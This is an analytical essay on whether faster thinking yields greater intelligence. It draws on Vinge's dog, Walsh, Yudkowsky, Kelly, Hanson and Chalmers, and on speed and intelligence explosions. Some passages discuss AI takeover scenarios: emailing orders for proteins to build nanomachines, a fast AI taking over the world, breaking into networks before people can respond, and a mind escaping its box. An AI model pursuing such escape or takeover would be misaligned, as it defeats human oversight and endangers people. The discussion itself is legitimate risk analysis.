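Some theories hold that speed improves reasoning. One is that fast thinkers can use information before it fades from working memory. If so, a drug that sped up thinking but not forgetting might well make someone smarter. An upload on a faster computer would not get this benefit, because its forgetting would speed up by the same factor and it would still lose information after the same number of steps.

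### An attempt to speed people up

Schubert's thesis included a paper titled "General intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing". Two years later she helped run an experiment that counts against the idea that speed itself causes higher intelligence. The experiment, reported in *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018), gave people nicotine through the skin to speed up their thinking. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which doses were real.

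The participants memorised short lists and then said whether a given item had been on the list. With nicotine, they answered faster and had an earlier P3, a brain wave that typically peaks about a third of a second after a person sees something relevant. Their intelligence test scores did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that greater speed does not cause greater intelligence, and that the structure of the brain may affect both.

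This experiment is the most direct human test of the claim, but it is a weak one. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract on the experiment by Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, reports 47 participants. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8% of the variation in reaction times and 5% of the variation in intelligence scores. The first result was statistically significant (p = 0.026) and the second narrowly missed significance (p = 0.078). With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on intelligence. Nicotine also acts on some parts of the brain more than others, so it is a poor imitation of speeding up the whole brain.

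### Trading time for ability

A standard model of simple decisions shows what a uniform speed-up would do, and when patience can replace ability. In the diffusion model, which Schubert used in her thesis, a person choosing between two answers gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of them. If both thresholds are equally far from the starting point, then

chance of the right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va/s²))

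Here v is how quickly evidence builds up in favour of the right answer, a is how much evidence the person needs before answering, and s² measures the noise.

Running the whole mind k times faster multiplies both v and s² by k. Their ratio stays the same, so at the same threshold the person is right exactly as often and decides in 1/k of the time. To be right more often at that threshold, they need stronger evidence relative to the noise, which extra speed does not provide.

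A less able person or model can also wait for more evidence before deciding. Suppose Ann gathers evidence at half of Ben's rate, with the same noise. If she waits for twice as much evidence as he does, she will be right as often as he is but take four times as long on average. If she gathers it at 1/n of his rate, she will need n² times as long to match his accuracy. A millionfold speed-up, like the one Vinge gave his prisoner, would therefore let Ann match Ben's accuracy and speed even if she gathered evidence at a thousandth of his rate before the speed-up.

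Time alone can make up for that very large handicap, but only if v is positive. If v is zero, Ann is guessing, and she will be right half the time however long she waits. If v is negative because she misunderstands the problem, waiting makes her more likely to choose the wrong answer. The dogs that kept pulling the string nearest the food may have been in this position.

The model works best for choices that take a second or two, where looking longer provides more evidence. Gonthier notes that researchers rarely apply it to tests like Raven's matrices. Someone stuck on a hard puzzle has usually seen everything on the page and needs a new idea. Nobody knows whether people have a small but steady chance of finding that idea as they keep working, or whether some people would never find it on some problems.

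### A few hours and a thousand years

None of these experiments comes close to the timescale of Vinge's question. Half an hour is about one seventeen-millionth of a thousand years. Reasoning tests also try to measure what people can already do, and leave them little time to learn. Someone with a thousand years could study logic, practise on thousands of similar puzzles and invent their own methods.

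Years of education can improve people's thinking in ways that a few extra minutes can't. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of schooling raises scores on cognitive tests by about one to five IQ points. The gains must level off at some point, because even one point a year would add up to an absurd thousand points in a thousand years, but nobody has observed a person for long enough to find out where. Schooling also depends on teachers who already know the answers.

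Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity, in 1907, to the finished theory in 1915. He had to learn new mathematics on the way, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. An average person might need a century to learn the mathematics and physics of 1907. They might then spend the remaining nine centuries on the wrong ideas, or lose interest, as some of Gonthier's students apparently did within a few minutes. Finney could be right, but the test results can't show it, because nobody tested had time to become good at anything.

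### What extra computing does for AI models

AI language models are easier to test over a wide range of thinking time because an experimenter can give one model thousands of attempts at the same problem without boredom or memory of earlier attempts affecting the results. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues used competition mathematics problems to compare a small model that did extra computing on each answer with a model about 14 times larger that answered directly, keeping the total computing equal. The small model either revised its answers or produced many, and a separate checking model helped to pick the best. On problems that the small model sometimes solved unaided, the extra computing was often enough to beat the larger model. On the hardest problems it helped very little, and the larger model was the better choice.

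*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, a 2025 paper by Runze Liu and colleagues, found the same pattern with a much bigger gap in size. It reported that a model with one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, could beat one with 405 billion on a set of mathematics problems. The smaller model also had a trained checker to choose among its attempts, and the best method depended on the model, the checker and the difficulty of the problem. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Nvidia, found that on some tasks their starting model failed however many attempts it was allowed, but succeeded after long additional training. More attempts could make up for lower ability when a model already had some chance of success, but a model that seemed to have none needed training, which changes the model itself. The models given more attempts were small by the standards of the time, so the results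 are better evidence of how time and ability trade off than of which problems are too hard for AI.

All of these experiments gave the models more steps rather than running them faster, so the results are relevant to the dog's thousand years of living but not to its speed. A model can also reread what it has written, so it has notes as well as extra time.

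## How much is a fast but no smarter mind worth against slower rivals?

A mind that thinks faster but no better than a person could still beat people at many things, as Vinge expected his prisoner to do. How much its speed is worth depends on how often it has to wait for something it can't hurry, and on what its rivals can do in the meantime.

### A thesis in an afternoon

In his 2014 book, Bostrom calls a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". His simplest example is an upload on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his figures. An upload running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

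These figures are about right if the mind already has everything it needs. At a factor of 10,000, three seconds give it more than eight hours with the book, and a four-hour afternoon gives it 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, which is plenty for a thesis. But a biologist may need cells that take a week to grow, and this mind would experience that week as 192 years.

Bostrom also imagined a mind sped up 10,000 times watching a friend drop a teacup. He thought the fall would seem to last several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup dropped from one metre actually lands in 0.45 seconds, or about 75 subjective minutes. Next-day delivery of the replacement would take 27 subjective years.

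*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind might partly cope with its slow surroundings by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Being small helps because many physical devices have response times proportional to their length, as Sandberg explains in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018). Hanson used the same idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of uploads. By this rule, a mind sped up 1,000 times would need a body less than two millimetres tall, which is too small to be much use for moving test tubes.

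Distance is a problem too. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of the speed of light, so a message from London to Sydney and back takes at least 0.16 seconds. To minds sped up a million times, that would feel like 45 hours, so a conversation between two of them would be about as slow as exchanging letters.

### One thing after another

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave a more general reason to value speed. He described time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, and called it "serial causal depth". A long series of discoveries, many of which depended on earlier ones, lets us do things that would have seemed like magic in the eleventh century. For example, nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Extra people can't shorten a series like this very much, but faster thinking might.

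Yudkowsky calculated that a conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10^12 remarks. A computer processor from 2013 could carry out about 10^14 steps in a row in one day. He recognised that this comparison overstates the processor's advantage, because one of its steps may be only a single multiplication.

Speeding up a mind therefore has different effects from adding more minds. In Hanson's book, running an upload twice as fast takes roughly twice as much computing, so the owner of a large computer can run either one upload at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 uploads at ordinary speed. The two options do about equally well at checking 1,000 separate contracts, but the single fast upload finishes much sooner when each step depends on the one before. A group also has to spend time communicating, as *Superintelligence 5* notes,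 though its members may bring a wider range of knowledge.

As evidence that human minds combine badly, Yudkowsky cited a 1999 online chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The game is weak evidence about speed, because Kasparov was the best player in the world and, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, had been reading the team's discussions.

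Yudkowsky also thought that science gains more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, but others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. If the easy discoveries are gone, a faster scientist will face the same harder problems.

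Despite all this, Yudkowsky did not expect faster hardware to be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. At 17 he had thought it would be, but by 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thought that people's hopes for superhuman AI confused intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he mocked the belief that a clever enough thinker can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and contemplating all the existing research. They would need new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks. Simulations don't avoid this delay, because researchers have to check them against real cells, which live at their own pace.

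Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but he denied that results would start arriving within a day or a year of the first superhuman AI. In a later essay, Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them, including that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* makes a similar argument about data. However quickly an AI learns, "a computer can't learn from what isn't there", and it may need knowledge that exists only in people's heads or facts about physical objects that video does not show.

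Kelly and Yudkowsky both discussed a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold, emails orders for artificial proteins to laboratories, and within days has the parts for tiny machines that can build better ones. Part of this scenario has since come true. One argument Yudkowsky weighed was that if an AI could predict protein structures by thought alone, such nanotechnology would probably follow very soon.

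In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which can take months for a single protein. Computing had replaced a great many experiments, but AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over roughly half a century. The nanotechnology in the scenario has not followed. AlphaFold does only one job, so we can't tell from it what a general mind would have done next, but the part of the scenario that came true needed no new experiments.

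### What waiting costs

Suppose a share p of the time a project takes is spent thinking, and the rest is spent waiting. If the thinking runs k times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the ride to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

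| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If thinking makes up a fraction p of the work in a project, faster thinking can speed up the whole project by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when half of the work is thinking and 10 when nine-tenths is. For a project that is half thinking and half waiting, going from thinking ten times faster to thinking a million times faster raises the overall speed-up only from about 1.8 to almost 2.

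Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting. A mind sped up 1,000 times would finish the thinking in less than seven hours. The waiting would still take a month, which the fast mind would experience as 83 years.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted a speed-up of about this size for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He guessed that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, working at 10 to 100 times human speed, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He expected only this tenfold gain largely because experiments take time and often have to follow one another. If speed were the AIs' only advantage, a tenfold gain at 100 times human speed would require thinking to make up about 91% of the work. Amodei's AIs are also smarter and more numerous than human scientists, so his forecast does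 not depend on that figure.

### Trading thought for experiments

The formula treats p as fixed, but a fast mind could change p. Waiting takes so much subjective time for such a mind that it has good reason to think much harder before each experiment.

Suppose a project is half thinking and half waiting, and that 20 times as much thought would cut the waiting to a tenth. A human team would be foolish to try this, since the project would take about ten times as long. For a mind sped up 1,000 times, the extra thinking takes very little time, and the project goes almost 17 times as fast, compared with about twice as fast without the extra thinking. The amount of waiting in today's human projects is therefore a poor guide to how much waiting a fast mind would face.

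On the If Anyone Builds It page, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to make this trade. A fast mind might find that old data already contain the answer, or look for a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could also run many quick, unreliable tests side by side. If each test is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority of 21 tests will be right about 97% of the time. Or it could skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true.

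Minds of human quality can replace some experiments with thought when they have to. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that software engineers try things constantly because each trial takes little effort, whereas the builders of space probes plan for years and fit as many experiments as they can into each probe. But planning has limits, since nobody has worked out the surface of a distant moon in enough detail to make sending a probe unnecessary.

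Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, in which improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that people can find and remove a bottleneck. But the project still took 13 of its planned 15 years, and someone had to build and test the new equipment.

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that waiting for instruments can't be what limits most research, because most laboratories close at night so researchers can sleep. Astronomers and particle physicists, who schedule every minute on their instruments, are exceptions. This argument supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory that works eight hours a day would get three times as much use from its equipment by working around the clock. Faster thinking would also fill the equipment's idle hours during the day, but after that the laboratory would need more or faster equipment.

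Yudkowsky replied that a fast mind would invest in building faster instruments. People have had little reason to build very fast ones while slow human brains were limiting the pace of the work. He also conceded that building better instruments takes longer than rewriting a program. In one footnote, a fast AI complains that it took over the world in four days but had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive, which implies a speed-up of about 1.8 million times.

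*Think Twice* (2013), an earlier reply to Kelly, argues that people often have all the pieces of a discovery for centuries before anyone puts them together. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but as far as we know nobody flew in one until 1783. Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical calculator with about 30 bronze gears, around 100 BC, and nobody built anything as complex for more than 1,400 years.

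These discoveries did not need new data, but they are poor examples of what speed can do, because the ancient world had plenty of time. Whole civilisations went well over a thousand years without thinking of the balloon. They lacked the right idea, or perhaps a reason to look for it, and *Think Twice* itself credits the missing discoveries to better thinkers rather than faster ones.

A fast mind could also choose work that involves little waiting. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's series *Situational Awareness*, argues that AI systems could do AI research entirely on computers, without the robots or laboratories that biology might need. Mathematics is an even clearer case, since Yudkowsky described it as limited only by how fast mathematicians think. But fast progress in mathematics is no substitute for a new antibiotic when you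 need one.

### Faster than a rival can react

A small speed-up can be very valuable in a contest. Suppose two firms race to create a product that takes ten years to develop, nine of them spent waiting. If one firm thinks a thousand times faster, it speeds up the project by only 11% but finishes almost a year ahead. If the first to finish gets the patent, the slower firm may get nothing.

Financial trading is the best existing example. Sandberg reports that delays in automated trading fell from seconds around 2000 to milliseconds in 2010, and that a one-millisecond advantage may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. People could not compete at that speed, even though the programs were no wiser than human traders. The programs also made mistakes that a person might have caught, as in 2013, when oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about a war from 40 years earlier.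 A program that paused to check the story would have lost its place to a faster one.

Speed matters in a conflict when it lets one side act before the other understands what is going on. Yudkowsky estimated that governments react in weeks or months, and individuals in seconds or minutes. If a government took a month to respond, an opponent thinking 1,000 times faster would have 83 subjective years to prepare its next move. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the related concern that people would have to make major decisions much faster than their institutions were designed to allow.

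Slow institutions therefore hold back a fast mind that needs their permission, but leave people exposed to one that doesn't. A fast mind that wants to sell a drug has to wait for the regulator, while one that breaks into a computer network might finish before anyone has begun to organize a response.

Hanson doubted that these advantages would let one project get far ahead of everyone else. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on their shared blog, he expected progress to come from many competing groups that trade with and learn from one another. If several groups can run fast uploads, each one's rivals are fast too. But Hanson thought speed would still be valuable overall. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's equations for an economy in which computers can replace skilled workers give a doubling time of a few months, against roughly 20 years for the world economy today. The computer workers are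 no smarter than people, and much of the growth comes from how cheaply their owners can make more of them.

Hanson was less impressed by speed alone. In September 1998, in an exchange collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he noted that progress had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years although human brains had not become faster. He added that computers had become much faster without speeding up progress much. Finney replied that computers might still have been too weak to make a difference. He also thought that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this was nothing new, because there had always been "lots more ideas than we can implement".

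The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a fuller version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and organisations have to learn to use it and change how they work. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit much from electric power, since their owners first had to redesign them around it. This is a strong reason to doubt that a fast mind could quickly transform other people's businesses, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could overtake them with a new business of its own.

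### Telling the dog's limit from the slow world's

Vinge's dog and Kelly's biologist fail for different reasons. We can tell which limit applies to a mind by considering whether it would do better if it could get the result of any experiment instantly. Kelly's biologist might then cure cancer within a week, but the dog would be no better off because it would not know what to ask.

Vinge and Walsh both base their arguments on the limited quality of the dog's mind. Kelly bases his on the slowness of the world, which he said would hold back better minds as well as faster ones. In his example, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption also applies to a brilliant inventor as much as to a fast one. Someone who accepts any of these arguments about waiting has no reason yet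 to agree with Vinge that better minds matter more than faster ones, since both would have to wait.

Amodei's argument also relies mostly on the slowness of the outside world. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of them.

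Complexity is a separate limit from waiting or poor-quality thinking. Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that small errors in a weather forecast grow over time, so for many predictions, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements. Thinking faster or better can't make up for missing measurements.

Even so, better forecasters have a large advantage over ordinary ones. Sotala describes a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so he doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. Good judgement seems to have helped them more than faster thinking could have.

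Yudkowsky and Soares argue from both speed and quality. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page on their book's website, they write that physics allows geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people, even before any improvement in the quality of thought. But the minds they speed up are already geniuses. They imagine a civilisation running at 10,000 times our speed and filled with copies of Marie Curie and the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky had likewise compared a fast AI to an entire human civilisation in a box with slow internet access. A single sped-up person of ordinary ability would have a much harder time getting out of the box than a civilisation would.

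### Four tasks for a fast mind

The slowest person in a conversation sets its pace, as Sandberg observes, so a fast negotiator will not reach a deal much sooner. But it will have more time to prepare each answer. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, a 30-second pause gives it more than eight hours to study the last offer and plan a reply. This is a real advantage over someone who has to answer on the spot. The advantage probably levels off, much as Gonthier's students ran out of useful things to do with unlimited time.

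The fast negotiator also can't work out the lowest price the other side would accept just by thinking. It would improve with practice only as fast as real opponents gave it feedback. Sotala cites research which found that chess masters and weather forecasters become true experts, while parole officers and stockbrokers do not, partly because they get little clear feedback. Having a thousand subjective years to think between a parole decision and its outcome would not supply the missing feedback.

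Speed is worth the most in a software contest, because the work is nearly all thinking. In a five-hour programming contest, a mind sped up 1,000 times has 5,000 hours to think, or two and a half working years. If a human competitor would spend five minutes of the contest waiting for tests to run, the fast mind would finish the same work in about 5.3 minutes, five of them spent waiting. That is nearly 57 times faster. It would almost certainly beat a person of equal ability, and would probably beat many more able people, since it could try thousands of ideas and use the tests to find which ones worked. It could still lose to a slow but brilliant rival on a problem that needs an idea it would never have.

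Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it 342 days after that publication. An infinitely fast designer would have saved two days. Even if a fifth of the remaining time went on planning, analysis and paperwork that a fast mind could have done almost instantly, the vaccine would have arrived only about ten weeks earlier. That could save many lives in a pandemic, but it is far short of a thousandfold speed-up.

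Amodei argued that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect. His argument has some statistical support, since a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. But someone has to think of the better drug first, and a trial must still run for two years to catch a side effect that takes that long to appear. Running a hundred trials at once would produce more drugs, but the first one would not be ready any sooner.

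**A new physical theory.** At 1,000 times the speed, Einstein's eight years of work on general relativity would take about three days. He needed few new experiments, and he could check the finished theory against an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured in the nineteenth century. In 1911 he predicted that the sun would bend starlight, but by only half the correct amount, and he fixed the error in 1915 by improving the theory. Astronomers tested the corrected prediction during the eclipse of May 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It page that waiting for this test held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell from the existing evidence that the theory was right.

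Other theories have had to wait for equipment that could test them. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't find it until 2012, after building a collider 27 kilometres around to look for it. An engineer who thought a thousand times faster might have finished the plans sooner, but workers would still have had to dig the tunnel.

Physics is also the task where quality of thought matters most. If Finney was right that an average person would never come up with general relativity, then an average person sped up a thousand times would fail just as the dog does, even with all the data. Einstein at that speed would have the theory within a week, but would then wait about 3,500 subjective years for the eclipse that tested it.

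## Does the dog argument count against an intelligence explosion?

Vinge expected an intelligence explosion, and he used the dog to argue that the world after it would be stranger than most people were imagining. In 2016 Walsh used the dog to argue that the explosion may never happen. Both agree that a faster dog would still think like a dog. Whether this counts against an explosion depends on whether the explosion would come from faster hardware or better design.

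### Walsh's faster dog

Walsh defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially. He thought machines would surpass people in only 30 or 40 years, but he gave six arguments, starting with the dog argument, against the runaway growth that others expected to follow.

Walsh argued that a faster dog "is still unlikely to play chess". He was answering people who point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and that its lead keeps growing under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

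Walsh said he was adapting Vinge's idea. Vinge gave his dog a thousand years and asked whether it would have any human insight at all, whereas Walsh mentioned no length of time and asked whether it would play chess. Leaving out the thousand years makes the dog's failure easier to believe, but it also makes the argument less relevant, because a very fast machine would have an enormous amount of subjective time. Chess is also an odd choice, since faster hardware has helped machines a great deal at it. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. However, its programmers had already given it a workable way to play, and the dog has no such method.

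Walsh supported his claim with a remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008: "Sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Pinker's evidence was a list of predictions that never came true, such as domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. The list is a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests only on how easily we can picture it, but it doesn't show what a faster mind could do.

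Walsh's own reason was that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not shorten. This is a separate objection from the dog, which Vinge expects to fail even with unlimited time. A fast machine would lack experience if it had to wait for a slower world, but it could solve this problem wherever its surroundings can run as fast as it does. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone in less than a day by playing about 44 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day would need about 12,000 years. Thousands of processors played these games in parallel, so the number of processors helped as well as their speed. The method works because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, which nobody can do for a hospital or a marriage.

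When Walsh republished the paper in *AI Magazine* in 2017, he left the dog passage unchanged but revised a later argument, cutting a claim that people use only a fraction of their brains' capabilities.

Walsh rewrote the dog argument for his book *2062* (2018), in a passage that Scroll.in published. In this version, the faster dog still can't talk, play chess or compose a sonnet, partly because it has no complex language. This is a better argument because Walsh names something the dog lacks that speed would not supply. His conclusion also became more cautious. In 2016 he had called the singularity improbable, but in the book he argued only that it isn't inevitable, and that processing speed alone "probably" won't bring it about.

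In the book he also noted that computers' clock speeds may have levelled off, and that machines now process data faster by doing many tasks at once. This is more like adding dogs than speeding one up and, as with Hanson's uploads, it helps less when each step depends on the one before.

In September 2026 Walsh used a dog very differently. In a CNA commentary, *How would AI kill all humans?*, he considered the claim that people can't predict what a superintelligence would do, which he compared to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He was describing the reasoning of people he disagrees with, and he found it annoying. But this dog is closer to Vinge's than his earlier one was, since it illustrates how little a weaker mind can grasp of a better one. Walsh neither repeated nor withdrew his argument about speed. He wrote that superintelligence is perhaps some distance away, because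 today's models are very good at particular problems but not more intelligent than people at everything.

### A runaway in speed

Six years before Walsh's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a "speed explosion" from an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). In a speed explosion, faster machines design still faster machines, while in an intelligence explosion, smarter machines design still smarter ones. He called the two logically independent because either could happen without the other.

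The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in *Staring into the Singularity*. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the work. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. The times add up to

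2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at each doubling, t years after the start, the speed-up factor is

4 ÷ (4 − t)

which grows without limit as t approaches four.

Nobody becomes smarter in this scenario. The engineers reach a factor of about a million after 20 doublings, roughly two minutes before the four years are up, and by then they have worked for only 40 subjective years. To work for a thousand subjective years within the four years, they would need 500 doublings and a speed-up factor 151 digits long, which is surely beyond what physics allows. But if they stopped speeding up at a factor of a million, they could work the remaining 960 subjective years in less than nine hours.

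Walsh's dog argument is a good reply to the claim that these engineers must end up superintelligent, but it gives no reason to think the speed explosion itself would fail. Sped-up dogs could never start one because, unlike people, they can't design chips.

Walsh did not say which proponents he was answering. Elsewhere in his paper he named the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who used current trends to predict a singularity around 2045. Yudkowsky had already marked his essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends, as Chalmers noted in 2010. Chalmers himself thought the main obstacle to AI was finding the right software.

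The assumption that every doubling takes the same two years of work is also wrong, though this matters less than you might expect. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea of a runaway, cites an estimate that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Over about 21 doublings, that means each one took roughly 15% more research than the last. If the trend continued, Yudkowsky's engineers would need about 4.7 years instead of four. Their speed doubles each time, which easily outpaces a 15% increase in the work.

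Waiting would slow them down much more. Suppose a factory takes three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers think. The first 20 doublings would then take nine years, and after that speed would double about every three months. It would keep growing but never reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the general rule that growth can't reach infinity unless the time taken to go round the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Even so, a machine that becomes 16 times faster every year would be worrying. Physical limits would have to stop it, and Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

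Some people argue that we have already seen such a feedback loop and that it did not lead to an explosion. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes Naam's example of Intel. The company uses its own chips to design the next ones, yet its growth has slowed. This shows that a feedback loop is not enough by itself to cause an explosion. But Intel's engineers kept thinking at ordinary speed while their computers got faster. In a speed explosion, the engineers would think faster too.

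### Would anyone notice?

Hutter also considered what outsiders would see as his virtual society's computers got faster. For a while, outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, falling further behind as they did. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record the details, and they could measure only coarse properties of the machinery, such as its heat. The more efficiently the society compressed its data, the more the data would look like random noise from outside.

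The minds inside would notice the speed-up only by looking out, and the people outside would appear to them "slower (but not dumber)". Hutter concluded that a speed explosion could happen without either side ever observing an intelligence explosion.

Watchers who could still make recordings could roughly test whether the minds were better or only faster by playing the recordings back slowly. Slowed down by the same factor, a recording of a sped-up dog would show an ordinary dog, and a recording of a sped-up engineer would show work that another engineer could follow. If the watchers couldn't follow the recorded work at any playback speed, speed alone would not explain it. The test could give the wrong answer if they started recording late, because after ten thousand subjective years even a society of ordinary people might have ideas that would take us decades to learn.

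Minds can cause trouble without being better than ours. Hutter expected that if the computers spread outwards instead of only becoming faster, people outside would compete for resources and have little choice but to flee.

### A runaway in design

Good's original argument begins with a machine that is already better than people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It doesn't depend on speed, so the dog argument doesn't count against it.

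Chalmers set out the argument more carefully. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expected people to build AI and then improve the method until it produced AI+. Each system would then design a better one until they reached AI++. He also assumed from the start that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, which is the point Walsh later used the dog to make.

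His argument depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer. After 49 generations, the latest would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. If each design took two subjective years, all 49 would take 98 years at ordinary speed and 36 days at 1,000 times that speed.

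If the gains halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, they would total only about 21%, and a faster clock would only bring the designers to that limit sooner. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he thought even a limited gain in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an explosion.

It isn't obvious what "100 times as intelligent" means. Walsh and Chalmers both pointed out that the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. Hutter gave the example of a chess program whose score, I, rises steadily from 0 towards 1, where 1 is perfect play. If you measure the same program's intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, the result goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play.

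Hutter has also worked on AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decisions on average across all the situations a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI, but if this average performance is the right measure of intelligence, then intelligence has a maximum. Hutter doubted that people are close to the maximum, but he couldn't rule it out. He added that near the maximum, a tiny advantage might still decide who survives, as a split second decides a race.

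### What a person can try and a dog can't

The main reply to Walsh is that a dog can't redesign minds, whereas people can at least try. Vinge allowed that his dog might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it, and a sped-up person might be able to do their own rewiring. Bostrom's claim that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others depends on the same possibility. In steps, the argument is:

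1. People working at ordinary speed would eventually design a mind better than their own.
2. A fast mind of human quality could do the same work in less time.
3. So a fast mind of human quality would soon design a better one.

Speed affects only whether an intelligence explosion would happen "soon". If the first step is false, people may be as unable to design a better mind as dogs are to play chess, and a thousand subjective years of thinking might not be enough.

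Walsh raises this possibility in his second argument. He asked why a runaway should begin at the human level of intelligence, and said that people who claim it does are assuming what they need to prove. We may not be clever enough to design a mind better than ours, or that mind may not be clever enough to design the next. In *2062* he added that the level is unlikely to be below ours, because if it were, we could simulate a machine at that level today and start the process. This doesn't quite follow, because we can't simulate a machine until we know how it works, and nobody can yet simulate even a dog's brain.

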